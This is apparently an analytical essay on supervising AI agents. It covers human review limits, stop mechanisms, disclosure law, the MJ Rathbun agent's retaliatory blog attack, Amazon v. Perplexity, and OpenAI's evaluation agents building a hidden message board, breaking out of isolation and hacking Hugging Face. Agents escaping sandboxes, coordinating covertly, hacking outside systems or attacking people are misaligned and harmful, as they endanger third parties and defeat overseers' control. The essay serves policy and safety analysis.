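Software can act too fast for supervisors to stop it in time, even when they are at their desks. On the morning of 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to a 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers. An obsolete function on that server began sending orders to the market without tracking which ones the market had already filled. It produced over four million trades from 212 customer orders.

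Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error. Knight had not designed those emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When engineers tried to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which set off the old function there too. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order.

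The program ran for less than an hour, on a weekday, in response to customer orders. It lost about $10 million a minute, so every minute the engineers spent on diagnosis cost more than most firms' annual budget for supervision. Accountability worked reasonably well afterwards. The SEC knew whom to charge, and Knight paid a $12 million penalty, but by then the firm had already needed a $400 million rescue.

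### What it takes to watch the fleet

One way to supervise the agents is to have people check their work. Suppose a reviewer needs 30 seconds per action. Checking 1% of the fleet's actions means 120 checks an hour, which would keep one reviewer busy around the clock. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so the operator needs 4.2 full-time staff, before allowing for holidays and sickness. Checking every action would take 100 reviewers at a time, or about 420 staff, which is more than the bathroom firm's entire workforce of 300.

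The 4.2 salaries pay for limited oversight. If the reviewer sees a random 1% of actions, the fleet will on average take a hundred harmful actions, over more than eight hours, before one reaches the reviewer. Harmful actions would reach the reviewer sooner if the sample favoured large orders and unfamiliar suppliers, as long as the harm is where the operator expects it.

Even this assumes that the reviewer recognises a harmful action on sight. People who have to approve one request after another tend to stop paying close attention, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) calls *approval fatigue*. In March 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Code's users approved 93% of its permission requests. By August, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, they approved 97%. On their own, these figures are weak evidence of carelessness, because most of the commands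 were probably safe.

Anthropic ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and partway through, the researchers replaced one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reports that only 13.6% of testers blocked it. The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, in *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, adds that the rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. At 120 checks an hour, the fleet's reviewer would reach fifty in 25 minutes.

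If that reviewer recognised harmful actions at the testers' average rate, the fleet would take about 735 of them before the reviewer caught one. That is about 61 hours' worth, almost as many as if the agents were left alone for the weekend. The testers' rate may well be too low for other work, because they had nothing of their own to lose and Anthropic was making the case for its "auto mode", in which a model judges each action. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, having a reviewer on duty clearly doesn't ensure that harmful actions are detected.

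People also seem to read more carefully when they are asked about something substantial. According to 华尔街见闻, Claude Code's users rejected 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of its single requests. A plan describes what the agent will do, whereas a request may show only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request had not made clear what the command would do to the files.

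Tiredness doesn't explain all of it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action let through 40% of the overreaching ones. Eighteen requests are hardly enough to tire anyone, so many participants probably didn't recognise a plausible extra action as overreach. A second group wrote standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and let through about 60%. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the request arrived, and then they usually said yes. When a model reviewed each action instead, about 46% of the overreaching actions got through, so the advantage of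 automated review in Anthropic's experiment may not carry over to everyday tasks.

Asking for more approvals can make a fleet less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who gets five requests and reads each one with a reviewer who gets three hundred and approves the malicious one near the end without scrutiny. On this view, human attention is limited, so an operator is safest requesting approval for far fewer than all actions. Attackers can exploit the same limit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out.

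Some evidence suggests that experienced users change how they supervise agents rather than stop supervising them. In Anthropic's February data, new users let Claude Code act without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and by their 750th session the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. That seems plausible when someone is at the keyboard, but users can't interrupt a run that continues overnight while they are asleep.

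### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to code review across a mid-sized software company, following 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a target of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code that a colleague would normally review before it is merged. By April 2026, output per developer had nearly doubled.

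Because the company had also grown, total volume was 3.1 times its early-2025 level. There were only 1.5 times as many human reviewers, so each had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many without comment.

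None of this visibly reduced quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and neither did the relative frequency of bug fixes soon after AI-written changes. Perhaps much of the lost review had been a formality, or perhaps the automated reviewers were good enough. The researchers warn that their measures miss many defects and that they can't rule out a decline in quality. The company was also an unusually favourable place to try this, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects. The study does establish that the company hit its target partly by giving up human review, and that management could not see this from the target itself, a count of merged changes.

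Public code shows a similar pattern, at least among the heaviest users. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations. Humans other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, and this rate held steady from early 2024. For developers who run fleets of agents, the rate fell from around 50% before agents were in use to below 30%. Some firms have given up human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the software company StrongDM's instructions to its agents, which include a rule that humans must not review the code.

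### When effort was the gatekeeper

Courts, regulators and complaints desks, like scientific journals, have relied on human effort to limit submissions. They seldom need a quota because writing a filing takes long enough that most people don't bother. In 2017, a flood of automated comments on net neutrality got round that limit, and the tools for producing such comments have since become far better.

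A more recent case is curl, a free program that a huge number of devices use to transfer data. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, ended its cash rewards for reports of security flaws at the end of January 2026. More than 15% of reports used to describe a real vulnerability, but from 2025 the share fell below 5%, and many of the worthless reports were fluent AI-generated text. A sender could produce such a report in minutes, while the project's small security team might spend hours showing it was wrong.

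But effort is a poor way to decide who gets heard, because it favors people with spare time or a lawyer. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no legal help or too little for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. If an agent helps a tenant answer an eviction notice at midnight, the court has more to read, but it also hears from someone it should have been hearing from already. Curl also benefited in autumn 2025, when a researcher used AI tools to search its code and sent Stenberg a long list of possible faults, which led to about fifty fixes.

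A rise in submissions therefore does not by itself indicate abuse, and an institution that makes filing harder again will shut out tenants as well as spammers. Stenberg's remedy was better targeted, since anyone can still report a flaw to curl but nobody gets paid for a bad guess. A refundable deposit might work similarly for commercial filings. Neither would suit an eviction court, which probably just needs more capacity, some of it automated.

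### Limits that work while everyone is asleep

Some controls don't need a person to be watching. Each of them holds down one term of the exposure formula.

A permission that expires limits how long agents can act without renewed approval. Suppose the fleet's authority to act lapses at 17:00 every day unless a manager renews it. A fault that begins at noon on Friday then produces 60 harmful actions before the permission expires, instead of 828 by Monday morning. However, the agents also do no useful work over the weekend. People can also start approving renewals without checking them, especially if the software offers to renew for a month. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that two coding agents, Copilot CLI and Codex, already distinguish between a single approval and one that lasts a session or longer.

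Rate limits reduce the number of actions. If each agent could take only six actions an hour outside office hours, the weekend's total would fall from 768 to about 77. The limit has to apply to the operator's whole account, because a limit on each instance doesn't cap the total if the operator or the agent can start more instances.

A spending limit caps the loss however long a fault lasts, even if the operator never detects it. Knight's $2 million limit would have done this if it had been able to block orders. But a spending limit only applies to harm done through payments. An agent can delete the supplier records or email the price list to a competitor without spending any money.

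Mandatory pauses are the most selective of these tools. The purchasing agent could order freely from familiar suppliers but hold the first payment to any new one for a full working day, which causes little disruption and covers a good share of the orders nobody could reverse. A pause can also follow signs of trouble. In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking a human if it can't make progress after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session. What happens when the human doesn't answer matters most. If the agent proceeds after an hour of silence, the pause protects nobody at night. *Let the Agent Do It?* also observes that agents tend to look for another route when someone refuses a request, so a hold on one payment method is no use if the agent can pick a different one.

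### Stopping in 35 seconds

A halt system shortens the time it takes to stop an agent. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes one that the company announced for its research computers in November 2026. Every research job gets an identification number, which the software that runs the models checks with Control Room before producing any output. Once a person or an automated monitor orders a job to stop, the system refuses all further requests from that job. The order can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the system keeps a temporary store of recent authorisations, which OpenAI needs to handle the volume of requests.

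Two features of the design seem particularly good. The stop doesn't depend on the job's own code, which researchers change constantly and which may be faulty. And *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every request fails if Control Room itself breaks down, so a breakdown also stops the models. Both features rely on OpenAI running the models itself and sending all the requests through a few shared paths. The bathroom firm could get some of the same effect by cancelling its agent's credentials at the bank and with suppliers, if it has a list of those credentials and someone awake to use it. Neither kind of stop can recall an email or cancel a signed contract.

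The 35 seconds also start only after the decision to stop, which can take much longer. In September 2026, a model in training found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, OpenAI's monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff were then unsure whether it was meant to stop, and someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

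Detection was quick. The delay came partly from the mechanics of stopping the run and partly from confusion over whether to stop it at all. Control Room fixes the mechanics. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already set itself targets for the decision in August. The company aims for an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. For likely breaches of critical security boundaries, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is the right default, because staff stop the activity when in doubt. OpenAI already had good reason to write the rule after the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, which unfolded over a weekend.

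### Duties measured in days

The law mostly moves more slowly than software agents do. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, and the article warns about their tendency to trust its output too much. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Routine purchasing is probably not a listed use.

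Article 14 does not specify how quickly someone must be able to stop the system. An agent that screens job applicants all night is in use all night, so on a natural reading someone must be able to stop it at three in the morning. An employer might still argue that a stop button and a trained manager who arrives at nine are enough. A rule requiring the employer to test and record how long a stop takes would be harder to satisfy with paperwork alone.

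American state laws do set deadlines, but for reports. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours from January 2027. Applied to the fleet of 200 agents, purely for scale, the various periods look like this:

| Period | Length | Harmful actions at 12 an hour |
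|---|---|---|
| Control Room's longest delay after an order to stop | 35 seconds | 0.1 |
| A ten-minute response | 10 minutes | 2 |
| OpenAI's targets for alert and decision, added together | 1 hour | 12 |
| The September run, from alert to shutdown | about 2.5 hours | 30 |
| Friday 17:00 to Monday 09:00 | 64 hours | 768 |
| New York's reporting deadline | 72 hours | 864 |
| California's reporting deadline | 15 days | 4,320 |

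The last two rows are not failures of the law, because a report exists so that a regulator can ask questions and warn others, and investigators need some days to find out what happened. A developer could stop a fault in a minute and still use the full 15 days to explain it. But a firm that treats the reporting deadline as its standard for a prompt response may act too slowly. Both periods also start when the developer learns of the incident, so a developer that takes a month to notice one can still report it on time.

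## Covert conduct: undisclosed, untraceable, unrecorded and concealed action

A deadline that starts when the developer learns of an incident is useful only if somebody learns of it. An agent's conduct can stay hidden in several ways, some of them unintended. It helps to distinguish them because a fix for one often does nothing for the others.

### Four kinds of covert conduct

Conduct is *undisclosed* if nobody tells the people affected that an AI is acting. Suppose the bathroom firm's purchasing agent signs its emails "Dana, Purchasing", and a valve supplier thinks it is haggling with a person. A line in the signature saying that the sender is an AI would fix this. The supplier still knows whom to sue if the invoice goes unpaid, because the firm's name is on every message, and the firm keeps all the messages.

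Conduct is *untraceable* if the people affected can't link it to an operator. A supplier might get an email from a free webmail account that begins "I am an AI purchasing agent" and orders 2,000 valves. The supplier knows it is dealing with an AI but not whose, and a clearer AI label wouldn't help. It needs a way to verify which company the agent is acting for, or payment in advance.

Conduct is *unrecorded* if no adequate record of it exists. The firm's agent might announce itself as an AI, phone the supplier from the firm's own number and accept a later delivery date in return for a discount. If neither side saves the call, they may later disagree about what the agent accepted, when that instance no longer exists. Someone can add a missing AI label or operator's name afterwards, but can't record a call that has already ended.

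Finally, conduct is *concealed* if the agent or its operator actively hides it. An agent can be labelled, traceable and fully logged, and still enter a false reason in the log for choosing an expensive supplier. More logging would only record more false reasons, so an auditor has to compare the log with evidence that neither the agent nor its operator controls, such as other suppliers' quotes. Testing beforehand may not help if the agent behaves differently during tests. Concealment is also more blameworthy than failing to disclose, because someone who alters an agent to get past a detector knows that others want to find it, whereas someone who never thought to label an agent may have meant no harm.

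*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts the remedies in a similar way, into agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. It points out that whoever serves the agent to its users can generally see everything it does, while the operator of a website it visits sees only what it does there. Whoever serves the agent may therefore also have the most reason to keep quiet. The paper adds that no good method exists for telling when an agent has started further agents, so an identifier on the first may not carry over to the others. Because all three measures threaten privacy and could concentrate power, the paper calls for more study before anyone adopts them.

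### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer Scott Shambaugh after he rejected its code, was untraceable, but it disclosed that it was an AI. Its website described it as an AI agent running on OpenClaw, a program that lets people set up autonomous agents on their own machines. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, called its code submission clearly AI-generated and noticed the crustacean emoji in its profile, a running joke among OpenClaw users. Shambaugh, in his own piece of the same title, explains that matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions. He had also set this task aside to teach beginners.

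Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)* dates the agent's account to 31 January 2026, ten days before the episode. Shambaugh later used public data from the code-hosting site GitHub to reconstruct 59 hours of unbroken activity, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The agent published its attack eight hours into this period. Shambaugh takes its activity at regular intervals, day and night, as good evidence that it was acting autonomously. The intervals suggest that nobody was typing, but they can't show what the operator had told the agent to do beforehand.

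During those days Shambaugh knew that an AI had written the post but knew nothing about who ran it. The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. According to The Decoder, the operator apologized, described the agent as a "social experiment" and claimed not to have commissioned the post or read it before it appeared. If that is true, the operator at first knew less about the attack than Shambaugh did. According to a copy of Shambaugh's later post on Longterm Wiki, the operator had switched between models from several vendors so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

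*Anonymous User's Two-Week Experience with OpenClaw AI Agent MJ Rathbun*, by bb88, quotes the operator's own statement, which includes the line "I'm not going to tell you who I am." Shambaugh therefore got only as much explanation as the operator chose to give, and had no power to ask a follow-up question or impose any consequence. By the usual definition, that is only a small part of accountability.

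Shambaugh's main recourse was to write his own account, which he spent hours drafting that same day. He first judged the attack ineffective, but within days he estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen sided with the agent, generally where people had followed a link to its blog instead of reading his version. He was unusually well prepared because he already knew how OpenClaw agents worked, had removed his personal details from data brokers and had frozen his credit reports. He doubts that the next thousand targets will be ready.

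That same week, the technology site Ars Technica covered the story using quotations from Shambaugh that an AI had made up. The use of AI was undisclosed, but readers knew who had published the article. Ars Technica withdrew it and admitted the error, and the reporter apologised by name. Shambaugh cites this as an example of accountability working. He got more redress from a known publisher that hadn't disclosed its use of AI than from an openly artificial agent with an unknown operator.

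There also seems to be no record, at least in public, of how the instructions changed for the agent in the Rathbun case. OpenClaw agents take their character from an instruction file called SOUL.md, which both the operator and the agent can edit. Shambaugh asked whoever owned the agent for the file's history, because only earlier versions could show whether a human told the agent to retaliate or it drifted into retaliating by rewriting its own instructions. GitHub's data can't settle that, and neither can the agent's own account, because it wrote in one comment that its operator had given it new guidance and also that it had deployed itself.

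### Undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members where people state an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. The accounts used invented identities, including a male rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a second model guessed the other person's age, gender and politics from their past posts so that the first could tailor its argument. The forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI comments, but the researchers argued that the study could only work if people didn't know the comments were AI-written.

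The researchers knew everything from the start and said they had checked each comment by hand before posting it. The university's ethics committee knew of the plan and had advised them to tell participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The forum's moderators found out in March 2025, when the researchers wrote to them after the experiment. Members did not find out until the moderators published an announcement on 26 April, so before then anyone who had taken advice from the invented counsellor had no reason to complain.

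After that, the moderators got a response fairly quickly. They complained to the university, which gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first declined to block publication because, it said, the risks had been small. Reddit banned the accounts and said it would make legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish. They never made their names public, but the moderators could still press the university, which had an address, an ethics committee and a reputation to protect. The members got little beyond the news that it had happened.

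This outcome depended on the researchers choosing to reveal themselves. Reddit said it had detected many of the accounts, but nobody seems to have connected them to an experiment. An advertiser or a government running the same operation would have had no reason to write to the moderators afterwards.

### What agents disclose by default

Reddit's rule against undisclosed AI relied on voluntary disclosure, which most deployed agents don't seem to provide. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used public material and correspondence with developers to document thirty prominent agents, and found that most did not by default tell users or third parties that they were AI. At least six used browser identifiers and network addresses that made their traffic look like a person's.

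The Index describes agents as they stood at the end of 2025. It also relies on what developers document, so it may underrate an agent that identifies itself if its developer hasn't published that fact. Still, a developer that wanted websites to recognise its agent would have to publish how to do so, because a website can't check an identifier that nobody has described.

### Disclosure duties and their gaps

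Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required disclosure since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people must design them so that people know, by the time the interaction starts, that they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Operators must label deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. EU lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems but not the main disclosure duty, though they gave systems already on the market a few extra months to mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect.

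Article 50 would have helped the members of r/ChangeMyView a lot, had it applied to them. It would have done almost nothing for Shambaugh, because MJ Rathbun was already open about being an AI and the article doesn't require anyone to tell the public who operates an agent. The article's main duty is to inform people, so on its wording it doesn't apply when there is no person on the other side, as may be the case when the bathroom firm's agent negotiates with a supplier's agent or clicks through a supplier's website.

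California's bot law, in force since July 2019, is narrower. It forbids using a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, but only if the aim is to deceive them in order to sell something or influence a vote. A bot that clearly discloses what it is doesn't break the law. The Zurich comments weren't meant to sell anything or influence a vote, and Rathbun didn't pretend to be human. The law also defines a bot as an account whose posts are all or nearly all "not the result of a person", and researchers who approve each comment by hand could argue that their comments are the result of a person. The law probably wouldn't cover "Dana" either, because it applies to public-facing websites and apps, and Dana uses email.

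### Amazon and Perplexity

Since neither law clearly requires an agent to identify itself to a website, companies have been fighting over this in court. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet with a built-in assistant that can shop for its user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon.

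Every browser identifies itself to websites with a short text called a user-agent string. The string sent by Perplexity's browser, Comet, matched Google Chrome's. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter sent to Perplexity on Amazon's behalf in October 2025, called this a disguise. According to the letter, Amazon noticed Comet's agent in August 2025, asked Perplexity to identify it and blocked it when Perplexity refused; within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version that got round the block. If this account is right, Comet's conduct went beyond non-disclosure to concealment. Amazon sued Perplexity in November.

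Amazon mainly argues that it can't manage risks from software it can't see. One such risk is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page and an agent reads and follows them. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* describes a demonstration in which a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page and the attacker obtained email from the user's Gmail account. Amazon also says that it has to keep paying staff to detect Comet, and that Comet may miss the best price or fail to add an item to an existing delivery.

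Perplexity argues that customers, not shops, should decide how to shop. It says Amazon dislikes agents because they "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*. A post on Educated Guesswork is sympathetic, and adds that browsers have imitated one another for years because websites withhold features from browsers they don't recognise. Chrome's user-agent string, for example, includes "Mozilla" and "Safari". The post also questions whether prompt injection alone explains the lawsuit, since ordinary browser flaws can do as much damage and Amazon doesn't sue over those.

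Another reason not to disclose an agent is that it may lose access if it identifies itself. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports that Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and confine them to the public parts of the site. A shopping agent that followed these terms could view products but not log in to buy them. A company in Perplexity's position can either comply and lose the feature it is selling or leave its agent undisclosed.

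The courts have so far avoided deciding whether an agent must identify itself. In March 2026 a federal judge in California barred Comet's agent from Amazon customers' accounts under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put the order on hold before it took effect. On 4 August the appeals court threw the order out. According to McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the court reasoned that the law punishes "whoever" gains access without permission, that "whoever" means a person, and that the agent is a tool, so the user was the one gaining access. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make criminals of ordinary people who use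 an agent.

The court limited its ruling to this one law and these facts, and Ropes & Gray note that Amazon can still enforce its own terms of service. That could be awkward for users, because they agreed to those terms but had no say in how Comet identified itself. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what the ruling means for them and sees no easy answer. He writes that website owners need some power to keep out hostile software, but will claim more of it than they need.

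MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that Amazon lost its renewed attempt to block Perplexity on 10 September. Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported the latest ruling on 1 December. A federal judge cut back the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead. The August decision had depended on which machine contacts Amazon's servers, so the result could differ where an assistant works differently.

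### Whether disclosure deters misconduct

Supporters of disclosure often expect it to prevent harm as well as inform people. They argue that if operators have to reveal that an agent is an AI, people will know what they are dealing with and can hold someone responsible when it misbehaves, and that operators will foresee this and take more care.

That argument assumes that operators will comply. Honest ones mostly will if disclosure puts them at little disadvantage, though Amazon's terms show how a website can make the disadvantage large. Someone who sets up an agent to harass people has no reason to comply. They are already planning something worse than leaving off a label, and the rule can't be enforced against them until they are found, which is difficult. A disclosure law therefore has most effect on operators who were already easy to identify. It can still help against the others if investigators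 find them by some other route, because a missing label is much easier to prove than an intention to harm.

The argument also assumes that a label gives a victim something to act on. This is true for some harms, but labels work much better against deception than against attack. A comment from an invented rape survivor would have fooled nobody if it had been labelled as AI-written. Even Shambaugh benefited from knowing that his attacker was an AI, because it meant the 1,100-word rant didn't come from an obsessive person who might come after him physically. But he still had nobody to pursue, and many readers took the agent's side even though it was open about being an AI.

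The claim that operators who expect consequences will take more care is reasonable for operators who know what their agents are doing. Rathbun's operator says they didn't read the post until it was public. If so, the threat of consequences for the post could not have stopped it unless it had made the operator watch the agent more closely or not leave it unattended for days. That works only if operators believe someone will trace the agent's conduct to them, and this operator had made sure that no vendor could see all of it.

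In Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, Adam Schiavi, a doctor and bioethicist, proposes that every agent acting in public should have a "human-of-record", a publicly named person who authorised what the agent may do and answers for it even when it goes beyond what was authorised. This would have given Shambaugh someone to pursue. It would also expose the operators of harmless agents to strangers' anger, and a dishonest operator could omit the name or invent one. Whether operators can be traced without publishing their names depends on the tracing methods and how much they intrude on privacy.

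The best reply to these objections is that a disclosure norm can work even if dishonest operators ignore it. If nearly all legitimate agents identify themselves, businesses have a reason to refuse service to those that don't, much as police can stop a car that has no number plates without knowing who is driving. The bathroom firm's suppliers could adopt such a rule now by rejecting any automated order without an identifier that they can check against a customer's account. They could then decline the anonymous request for 2,000 valves without finding out who sent it.

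In September 2026 Amazon blocked Muse, a new assistant from Meta, which it could do without a court order. Shoppers who had sent Muse to the store saw a notice that "an unauthorized AI agent" was violating Amazon's terms. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports Amazon's complaints that Meta never told it Muse would visit and that the agent doesn't identify itself while browsing. Amazon also says that Muse appears to capture customers' login details, but Meta says that Muse can't see passwords.

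But a website can refuse agents that don't identify themselves only if it can tell them from people who don't either. Suppliers can do this because they know their customers and can require an identifier from all of them. Amazon has to let in millions of people who carry no proof of being human, and it said in its suit that it couldn't distinguish Comet's activity from theirs. Websites could ask everyone for a personhood credential, but hardly anyone has one yet.

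The norm also gives websites a power they can use for other purposes. Amazon's spokesperson compared Muse to a food delivery app, which ought to respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is fair, but Amazon also earns money from the advertisements that an agent skips, so it has reasons to turn away even safe agents. If websites refuse even the agents that identify themselves, every agent has a reason to stay silent, and silence is no longer suspicious. A website that wants agents to identify themselves probably has to offer them something in return, such as permission to log in and buy things on stated conditions.

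Refusal also protects only the party that refuses. Matplotlib turned Rathbun away for being an AI, and the agent responded by attacking Shambaugh on a blog that matplotlib did not control. GitHub hosted both the blog and the agent's account, so it was in a better position to act. It could have suspended both to stop the agent from posting there, but this would not have revealed to Shambaugh who was behind it.

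## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and it took a week for either company to find out whose agents they were. In the earlier attack on Shambaugh, the operator knew the agent was theirs, even though Shambaugh didn't know who ran it. OpenAI's agents should have been easier to oversee than most, because OpenAI had trained the models, ran them on its own systems and set the agents their tasks, which made it vendor, operator and principal at once.

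The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran the test without the filters that normally stop them from hacking. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. But the agents could all install software from the same internal package store, and some discovered they could leave messages there for the others.

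### Who knew what, and when

Most of these dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026.

| Date in 2026 | What people could see | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Nobody notices an agent's first message in the package store | Nothing |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | The news does not reach the leaders who later handle the July outage |
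| Saturday 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the evaluation and the message board | On-call staff advise that there is no need to stop the evaluation |
| 4–5 July | The agents' heavy use knocks out the package store, and responders find that agents had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI takes the store offline, then rebuilds it |
| 7 July | OpenAI has closed the gaps it knows about | It resumes the evaluations |
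| Saturday 11 to Monday 13 July | Agents are inside Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face shuts them out on Monday |
| 16 July | Hugging Face knows that AI agents broke in, but not whose | It discloses the intrusion |
| Sunday 19 July | An alert shows OpenAI unusual activity in its own systems | It starts stopping the evaluations |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
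| 21 July | The public learns whose agents they were | OpenAI discloses its part |

By 27 June OpenAI's monitoring tool had raised an alert, and responders had traced the activity to ExploitGym and recognised the message board. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice to let the evaluation continue. The alert was about agents scanning a network, which may have looked normal in a hacking test. The agents had gained administrator control of the package store on 26 June. OpenAI discovered this eight days later, and only because the agents had overloaded the service.

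Staff then treated the episode as a security flaw. They blocked the known routes, rebuilt the store and reported the weakness to its developer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of this response didn't know about the message board or why it mattered, although responders had identified it the week before. The rebuild wiped the board, but the agents still had the same reasons to use one. An agent reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July, and a new message board was running by that afternoon.

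OpenAI may have had earlier chances to act. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report that two employees had emailed executives months beforehand about poor monitoring during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so that models could come out on time. *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times in September, reports that an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and begun probing the site by 13 May, but no evidence that they got in. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the May event, but researchers told Reuters that the probing seemed to go beyond what the company had described.

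The day after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 19 July at 12:03 UTC, an alert about a separate attack, on OpenAI's research systems, led OpenAI to its own agents. Staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In that time, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster. The targets OpenAI set itself in August would allow one hour for such a response.

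### How well the numbers hold up

The best check on the scale of the incident is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning.

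The investigators found that about 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and posted over 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, the great majority of which never used it. About 700 of the 1,200 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. To check whether they had missed many participants, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents they had identified accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity.

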